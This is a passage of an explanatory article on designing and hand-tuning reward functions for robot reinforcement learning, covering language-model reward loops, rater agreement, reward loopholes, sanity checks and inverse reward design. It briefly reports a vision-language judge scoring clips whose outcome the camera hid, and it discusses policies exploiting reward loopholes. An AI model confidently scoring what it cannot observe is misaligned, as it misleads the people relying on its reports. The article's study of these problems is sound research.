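They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written reward, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. On this measure, two rewards that favour the same policies have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the machine-written rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 away, and the distance rose slightly over five rounds. Rewards closer to the hand-written one didn't produce better policies. Many different rewards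 seem to work about equally well on these tasks, so there may be no single correct set of weights for a tuner to find.

Revising rewards did help on harder tasks. In a separate test, the researchers used 16 training runs either for one round of 16 rewards or for several smaller rounds. This made no clear difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, but the single round did worst on the other three, including inserting a peg. A tuner may therefore gain little from many more rounds if the first attempt nearly works, and more from looking at the result and revising if the robot hasn't learned the task.

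Ma and colleagues had found a larger benefit. With GPT-4, two rounds of 16 rewards beat one round of 32 on both their groups of tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that newer models write better first drafts and leave less to fix, but the BIRD researchers didn't vary the language model, so their results can't confirm this.

They also tested 30 design choices by adding each to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

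- keeping the version of each policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

Neither general advice on reward engineering nor feedback on each reward term, which human tuners rely on heavily, was among the four choices that clearly helped. Ma and colleagues had reported that removing their statistics on individual terms lowered scores by 28.6%. The other choices may still have small benefits, because nine tasks and five runs per setting leave wide margins of error. One of the four successes may also be luck, since with 30 choices and 95% intervals, about one would look helpful by chance even if none were.

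Lee and colleagues found that watching the robot made the most difference. On two difficult tasks, adding video analysis to a Eureka-style loop raised the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83 and a score for how well the behaviour matched the instructions from 0.35 to 0.82. However, a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the second score from video, so that score would not reflect any problems that both GPT-4.1 and the model inside the loop missed.

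Nobody in these experiments tuned a reward by hand within the same budget. The results show what a language model gains from repeating the loop, but a person who notices a dragging foot might gain more from each round.

### How well two people agreed

Two of the BIRD researchers also rated 257 video clips of trained policies by eye, without knowing which method had produced each one. Most clips had only one rater. On five-point scales, they rated how completely the robot had done the task and how natural the movement looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the robot to do it.

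On the clips that both had rated, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion (only 24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (only 17 clips), where 1 means identical rankings. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness, so the difference could be chance.

The raters also saw some clips twice without being told. They gave the same completion rating 84% of the time but the same naturalness rating only 62% of the time, again on a small number of clips (19 and 16). Someone comparing two similar gaits from consecutive training runs may therefore change their preference on a second viewing. Rating both clips again later, in random order, would show whether the preference is stable.

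The researchers then compared the completion ratings with the scores the benchmarks calculate from the simulation. The table shows both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Robot arm pushing, opening, inserting | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies that hop, swim or balance | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
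| Assistax | Robot arm caring for a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away for them to see whether the tool was touching its target. The simulator's measurements are more trustworthy than the raters there. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark because its hand-written reward gave credit for upright forward movement that they didn't consider walking or crawling. A tuner would have good reason to trust the raters over the reward there.

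People can also prefer behaviour that scores worse on the task metric. Ma and colleagues showed 20 people two videos of a running humanoid, one produced with Eureka's best reward and the other with a reward that GPT-4 had revised after a person described what was wrong with the gait. A large majority preferred the second, although that robot ran slightly slower.

### What video hides

In one task from the Assistax benchmark, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. Simulators usually treat bodies as rigid, so the skin doesn't dent, and a crushing contact can look the same as a gentle touch on video.

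Force is easy to log, but an average over the episode could hide a brief spike, so the tuner should record the maximum too. The same applies to walking robots, whose feet can strike the ground hard for a hundredth of a second, which is shorter than one frame of ordinary video.

Speed is also harder to judge by eye than it seems, especially when the gait is poor. A robot that walks at 0.8 m/s when commanded to walk at 1.0 m/s falls only one metre behind in five seconds. If the camera follows the robot, the viewer has only the floor as a reference. They could easily miss the error, although it lowers the reward by about 0.22 per step with the A1's weights.

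A vision-language model has the same problem when it judges video. In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5 judged poor policies about as accurately as the human raters, but its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. It was least reliable when choosing between policies that already worked, which is where most fine-tuning takes place. In some clips the camera angle hid the result, but the model scored them anyway, and the researchers found the fault only when they watched the clips themselves. They recommend giving such judges relevant measurements, such as velocity when the task is about speed, which would also help human judges.

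### High scores for strange movement

In the humanoid experiments, a high score on a hand-written reward did not ensure natural movement. The researchers collected 67 clips of learned policies for walking and crawling, and nine scored above 75% on HumanoidBench's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed frantically as they moved.

Raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of their 73 ratings on HumanoidBench, so high scorers were not unusual in looking unnatural. The nine clips alone therefore don't show whether the reward encouraged strange movement or the training produced nothing better.

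Stronger evidence comes from two controllers that the researchers programmed by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the HumanoidBench reward as a product of terms for posture, speed towards 1 m/s and low control effort. None of these terms, as described, measures which way the robot faces or whether its legs alternate.

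This evidence comes from two simulated humanoid tasks and two raters, who both worked on the study and knew its purpose. The 67 policies had also trained on machine-written rewards, and some of the searches had used the benchmark's reward to choose between candidates, which could have favoured policies that exploited any loophole in it.

Benchmark designers write such rewards mainly so that researchers can compare learning algorithms, and they may never have tuned them for a physical robot. The walking rewards that engineers use on hardware usually have more terms, and some would give the backward hop a low score. If the tracking term measures velocity relative to the robot's own heading, as osrbot's does, a robot told to go forwards at 1 m/s earns almost no tracking reward for hopping backwards at that speed. It would still earn the full tracking reward for hopping forwards, as Jahany's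 quadruped did.

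## What repeated adjustment does to the reward's relation to intent

A reward that scores hopping as highly as walking doesn't fully describe what its designer wants, even if training with it happens to produce a good walk. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the reward is meant to state the goal or to serve as a training tool. Researchers have treated rewards both ways, and hand-tuning tends to turn a statement of the goal into a training tool.

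### Stating the goal or training the learner

In the *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward communicates "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

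For a robot, the line between "what" and "how" is less clear. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot arm gets +1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky motion. Jerky motion can damage motors, so a designer may want to avoid it for its own sake. A reward for moving diagonal pairs of legs together is closer to advice, because few designers care which legs move together if the robot walks steadily. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto also depart from their rule elsewhere in the book by adding an exploration bonus to a reward.

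Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward as a tool for achieving high fitness. In their version of the reward design problem, a fitness function replaces the task metric and scores everything an agent does over its lifetime. Their definition doesn't require the reward to resemble the fitness function, and the best reward for one learner may be a poor one for another.

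In their experiments with the original version of Hungry Thirsty, the plain task reward, which matches the fitness function, did very poorly with a simple learning algorithm. The best of 3,240 rewards differed from the fitness function by also penalising thirst, at 0.04 a step while the agent was hungry. Much larger penalties did worse because the agent drank too much and ate too little.

In a second experiment, the agent had to find food in closed boxes, but in one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening even empty boxes, so it already knew how to open them when food appeared.

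### How the loop turns a goal into a tool

A designer's first draft of a reward often states part of the goal. Someone who wants a robot to follow speed commands without straining its motors writes a tracking term and a torque penalty. Suppose the trained robot drags its feet. The draft may have left out something the designer wants, or it may be adequate and the training run was too short to find a better gait. Both look the same on video, and changing the reward is an easy remedy for either, so the tuner adds a foot-clearance term.

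The tuner keeps the new term if the next policy looks better. Whether it looks better depends on the learning algorithm, its settings, the training time, the simulated terrain and the other weights at the time. After 40 rounds, the weights include many corrections that worked under those conditions.

The tuner stops adjusting the weights once the policy is acceptable. That judgment depends on everything the tuner wants from the gait, including qualities that no reward term measures. The configuration file records the weights but not the reasons for accepting the policy. Much of the tuner's intent therefore affects the choice of policy without being expressed in the reward.

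This would happen even if the tuner made no mistakes, because the tuning loop is a manual version of the search that Singh and colleagues define. It selects rewards by how one learner behaves after training on them.

Some changes do bring the reward closer to the goal. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate when the designer is deliberately building a shaping reward, which exists to help the learner, or when watching the robot changes the designer's understanding of the task and the designer changes the reward only to match. An example of the second case is a tuner who sees a joint hit its limit and penalises this because it damages the robot.

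A finished walking reward usually mixes goals with training aids, and the weights don't show which is which. The difference matters when terms conflict. Using more energy to avoid a fall is a sensible trade between two goals, but risking a fall to keep diagonal legs in step sacrifices a goal for a training aid. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return for each. Of the ten driving papers they studied closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of the eight explicitly separated it from the true reward.

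### A foot-clearance weight

A simple model shows how little a tuned weight may reveal about the designer's priorities. Suppose the designer wants the feet to rise 8 centimetres, enough to clear a door sill. The reward adds *wh* for lifting the feet to a height of *h* metres, and the extra effort costs *ch*² through the other penalties. The height with the highest total reward is

$$h^* = \frac{w}{2c}$$

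With *c* = 5, a weight of 0.8 gives 8 centimetres. The table shows what happens if the effort penalties double, or if the training runs are so short that the robot reaches only half the best height.

| Situation | Clearance weight | Best height | Height after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalties, full training | 0.8 | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| Doubled penalties | 0.8 | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Doubled penalties, corrected weight | 1.6 | 8 cm | 8 cm |
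| Short training | 0.8 | 8 cm | 4 cm |
| Short training, corrected weight | 1.6 | 16 cm | 8 cm |

The designer wants 8 centimetres in every row, but the tuner doubles the weight whenever something else needs correcting. If we read the weight as a preference and use the A1's tracking term, a weight of 0.8 makes one more centimetre of clearance worth about 0.007 m/s of extra speed error, and a weight of 1.6 makes it worth twice as much. The designer chose neither figure and may see no value in a ninth centimetre.

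The reward in the last row could cause a problem later. If someone trains with it for longer, the robot may start lifting its feet 16 centimetres. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a final reward.

### Behaviour the tuner never saw

A reward function assigns a number to every possible motion on every terrain, but the tuner has checked it only against the rollouts they watched. If the clearance term measures the foot's height above the simulator's floor instead of the ground directly beneath the foot, no rollout on flat ground could reveal the mistake, because the two heights are identical there. On a stair 20 centimetres up, a foot that drags along the step scores as if it were 20 centimetres in the air.

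The experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty had a similar problem, since only 47% of their rewards were still valid in the hardest layout.

The best policy under the final reward may also be quite different from the accepted one. Suppose the clearance term adds up the heights of all four feet. A robot that holds one leg high and limps on the other three might score higher than one that trots. PPO may never find the limp, because it learns to trot early and improves that into a good trot, which the tuner accepts.

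Collecting reward in a way the designer didn't intend is called specification gaming or reward hacking. Knox and colleagues think both names wrongly imply that the learner is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward, so they prefer the term "loopholes". The tuning loop is good at removing loopholes that the learner finds and the tuner can see, such as a robot crawling on its shins. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. A subtler loophole remained in a racing game, where the reward favoured the middle of the track and kept the car off the best racing line.

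Tuning by hand tends to remove the loopholes a designer can see in rollouts, so those that remain are likely to be ones the learner hasn't found yet or ones that don't show on video, such as a robot arm pressing too hard on a patient.

Knox and colleagues describe a test for suspected loopholes, in which the designer estimates the return for the faulty rollout and for the same rollout with only the fault removed. If the faulty version has a higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If it has a lower return, the reward already discourages the fault, and the problem is more likely in the training. For the robot that dragged its feet, this test would help the tuner decide whether to change the reward or train for longer.

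### Wants that change during tuning

Designers often don't know exactly what they want until they see a robot do something else. Few people would think to write "don't walk on your shins" in advance. Similarly, in He and Dragan's driving study, *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the scenes that experts rated most revealing included some where the car narrowly avoided a collision. The car broke none of the study's seven rules for bad driving, but the near misses raised the question of how close was too close.

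He and Dragan also kept those rules out of the reward on purpose, because breaking one can be right in unusual situations. For example, braking hard is uncomfortable for passengers but justified when there is an accident ahead.

A tuner's standards can also slip. After 30 poor gaits, a mediocre one may look good, or the tuner may decide that a slight stutter was never a problem. A change in standards can feel the same as learning something about the task. None of the studies discussed here measured how often standards slip during tuning, but some raters gave the same clip a different naturalness score on a second viewing, so such judgements aren't stable. A tuner can guard against this by writing down what counts as acceptable before starting and dating every later change. Rewatching an early rejected clip alongside the final one would also help.

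### The case for judging only the policy

An engineer could reasonably reply that none of this matters, because the reward function is a training tool and only the policy runs on the robot. If the policy walks well, the reward has served its purpose, however the policy that maximizes it would have behaved.

The Hungry Thirsty results of Singh and colleagues support this view, since a reward that stated only the goal would have produced worse agents. Engineers can also test a policy directly by counting falls and measuring speed errors and contact forces. These tests are more relevant to safety than whether the weights reflect someone's priorities. Nobody has a formula for a steady gait, so a walking reward can't state the whole goal.

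This defence is strong when engineers test a policy thoroughly, freeze it and use it in conditions like those of the tests. It is weaker when someone reuses the reward.

### When the reward outlives the policy

An engineer might retrain the policy after fitting a heavier battery or changing the algorithm's settings. The decision to accept the old policy doesn't apply to the new one. Booth and colleagues found a reward in Hungry Thirsty that was especially sensitive to the discount factor. Agents trained on it were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an episode at a discount factor of 0.8, compared with about 6 at 0.99. They picked this example because the gap was so large, so the gap would be smaller for most rewards.

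The engineer can inspect the new policy and tune again if necessary, so retraining mainly adds work. The risk is greater when another team copies the weights, because that team gets the numbers without the original tuner's standards.

*FastTD3* (2025) has the clearest humanoid example of a reward that suits one learning algorithm but not another. FastTD3 reuses stored experience, whereas PPO learns only from its latest rollouts. With an existing reward for the G1 humanoid, PPO learned to walk naturally, but FastTD3 learned abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. The researchers suspected that the reward had been tuned for PPO, so they strengthened the penalties until FastTD3 walked well. When they trained PPO on the new reward, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly.

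The designer wanted a natural walk from both learners, but each needed its own weights to produce one. The two sets of weights therefore can't both accurately measure how much the designer values calm arms. However, the researchers judged the gaits by eye and the algorithms differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show that FastTD3 earned more reward by swinging the arms. Comparing the two policies' returns under the same reward would show whether it did.

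Better optimisation can also improve the behaviour. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a simulated runner on one reward with three algorithms. TD3 and SAC, which both reuse stored experience, reached higher returns than PPO and produced more athletic gaits. Their runners covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while PPO's runner took shorter strides and covered about 60. TD3 was the project's default algorithm, so the researchers had probably developed the reward with it. Sprinting also has a goal that is easy to measure.

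Changing the terrain can expose mistakes in the reward, like the clearance term on the stairs. A frozen policy can fail there too, either because it learned from a reward that was wrong for stairs or because it never practised on them. Retraining on stairs with the same reward wouldn't help, since the robot would learn to drag its feet along the steps.

Researchers often use a reward to compare learning algorithms. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots imitate recorded movements, compared three algorithms on 13 movements with five seeds each. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080, nearly the reverse of the sprinting result. *LocoMuJoCo* gives these returns as one reason for recommending PPO by default.

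All three kept the robot going for about 900 to 925 of 1,000 steps, so the difference lies mostly in the reward per step. The developers used the same reward and settings file throughout, and either may suit PPO better. A measure outside the reward, such as the average error in joint position, would show whether PPO's imitation was also closer.

Knox and colleagues warn that comparing algorithms on a hand-tuned reward tends to favour whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning. Booth and colleagues add that the same bias can mislead researchers who remove part of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with that part in place, removing it may lower the return even if it isn't useful in general.

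They also ranked the 107 rewards from their study of experts under each of four algorithms, by how well agents trained on them performed. The agreement between any two rankings was between −0.08 and 0.25, where 1 means identical. These rewards had already passed the easy-layout test, which may have left fewer real differences to rank, but the result gives little reason to expect a reward to rank similarly under another algorithm.

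### Checking the reward on paper

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks that a designer can apply without training anything new. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the last four is a warning. For each check, the table gives the driving example from Knox and colleagues and a matching question for a walking robot.

| Check | In the driving papers | For a walking robot |
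|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 papers rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the lane centre | Does a term reward a gait pattern that nobody needs? |
| Order of preferences | 7 of 9 rewards ranked crashing halfway above staying parked | Does falling halfway earn more than standing still? |
| Tolerance of risk | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's | How many falls would the reward accept? |
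| Learnable loopholes | A racing car stayed in the middle of the track | Does a fault seen on video raise the return? |
| Missing attributes | Ignoring passenger comfort (a hypothetical example) | Does any term measure how hard the feet land? |
| Redundant attributes | Penalising both collisions and repair costs (hypothetical) | Do several penalties measure the same trembling? |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process used it | Which weights correct for the learner? |
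| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers left out details | Are the time step and discount factor in the paper? |

The A1 weights fail the check on the order of preferences. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s for 20 seconds, and ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues do. The example trot earns about 2.0 per second, so a robot that trots for ten seconds and then falls earns about 20. A robot that stands still for all 20 seconds earns at most about 15.6, mostly for not turning. The robot that falls earns more, although the owner of a physical robot might well prefer it to stand still.

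Adding a fall penalty could correct the order, but the size depends on how much risk the owner accepts. Suppose the owner would rather not use the robot at all if it fell in more than one episode in 100. A successful episode earns about 40, so a fall penalty *P* has to satisfy

$$0.99 \times 40 + 0.01 \times (20 - P) = 15.6$$

This gives a penalty of about 2,400 per fall, compared with 4 for the G1's fall weight after scaling by the time step.

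A penalty of 2,400 would probably teach an untrained robot to stand still. Knox and colleagues discuss the same objection for cars, and suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A tuner could also leave the training reward alone and use the larger penalty only to compare finished policies.

### Checking the reward against recordings

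The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores how well a reward's ranking of recordings agrees with a person's, without needing a correct reward for comparison. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* says most earlier measures of a reward's quality either needed one or gave only a yes-or-no answer. The paper also proves that potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of recordings with the same starting conditions, so adding it to aid training doesn't lower a reward's score on them.

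Tuning by hand already produces the rollouts needed to check the final weights. If the tuner saves the rollouts of rejected policies, along with the total of each unweighted term, they can calculate every rollout's return under the final weights without more training. If a rejected gait scores higher than the accepted one, the reward doesn't match the tuner's judgment. This check can't reveal a loophole that no policy has used yet.

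*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* goes further and lets a program learn the reward from the preferences. The program adjusts a reward model to raise a smooth version of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of two recordings, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in return. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so one badly mistaken label can't dominate the result.

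Across three simulated tasks, this method matched or outperformed the usual way of learning from preferences. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it also captured different driving styles more distinctly. Because the preferences are about behaviour and not tied to a particular learner, a designer could reuse them after changing the algorithm. But the learned reward is still a guess for motions that weren't in the recordings.

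### Inverse reward design

Another response is to make the robot uncertain whether its reward matches the designer's intent. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind. They contrast their setting, where the reward differs from the goal because the designer makes mistakes, with that of Singh and colleagues, where the best reward can differ from the goal because the learner is limited. A hand-tuned walking reward probably differs for both reasons.

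The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

$\tilde w$ is the written weights and $w^*$ is the true ones. $\xi$ is a path the robot would take in the training environment if it followed the written weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the total of each term along that path. $\beta$ is larger for a more competent designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible set of true weights from the written weights.

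Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The designer thinks of dirt and grass but forgets lava, which appears only in the test environment. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses lava, and a safe route takes eight. The designer might not care about lava, or might want a penalty of 6 for crossing it. The training environment has no lava, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both preferences.

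| Route | If lava costs 0 | If lava costs 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Long, around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

In the simple versions of their experiment, this robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often crossed it. This robot also avoided the lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, but it did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

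Because the method is cautious, the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available terms and that the designer's mistakes are random. The second assumption probably fails for hand-tuned rewards, because experts who rank states by how good they look make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

It is also hard to apply to a walking robot. The calculation requires knowing how the robot would behave under many alternative rewards, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by planning in a small grid. With PPO, each alternative would take a training run, so 1,000 alternatives at 20 minutes each would take two weeks on one machine. The model also treats the robot as a nearly optimal planner, so if a tuner raised the clearance weight because training was too short, the change would count as evidence that the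 designer cares about clearance.

### Assisted reward design

He and Dragan use the same reasoning earlier, while the designer is still working. Their system uses the rewards written so far to estimate which true rewards are plausible, then proposes the environment where the designer's next reward would best narrow them down. The designer writes a reward that works there, and the cycle repeats.

They compared this with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded roads. With simulated designers, their method recovered better rewards than either. With the 14 robotics experts, it also produced the final rewards that led to the fewest violations of the seven rules in new environments. Crowded roads were less useful than they seemed, probably because earlier rewards already worked on them. One revealing scene was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward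 led to a crash.

All the experts came from He and Dragan's own institution, and the cars were simple enough for a planner to control without any learning. He and Dragan say that combining their method efficiently with reinforcement learning is an open problem. They also assume that one set of weights gives the desired behaviour in every environment, which is doubtful for a walking reward that contains many corrections made for one learner. The method offers no protection if the robot later meets conditions very different from those available during development.

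A tuner could try a rough version by hand. After accepting a reward, they could train ten policies on slightly different weights, which would take a little over three hours at 20 minutes each. They would keep the ones that look equally good on flat ground and run them on slopes, on stairs and at unusual speeds. They could first watch the conditions where the policies differ most, since those are the ones the original rollouts left undecided.
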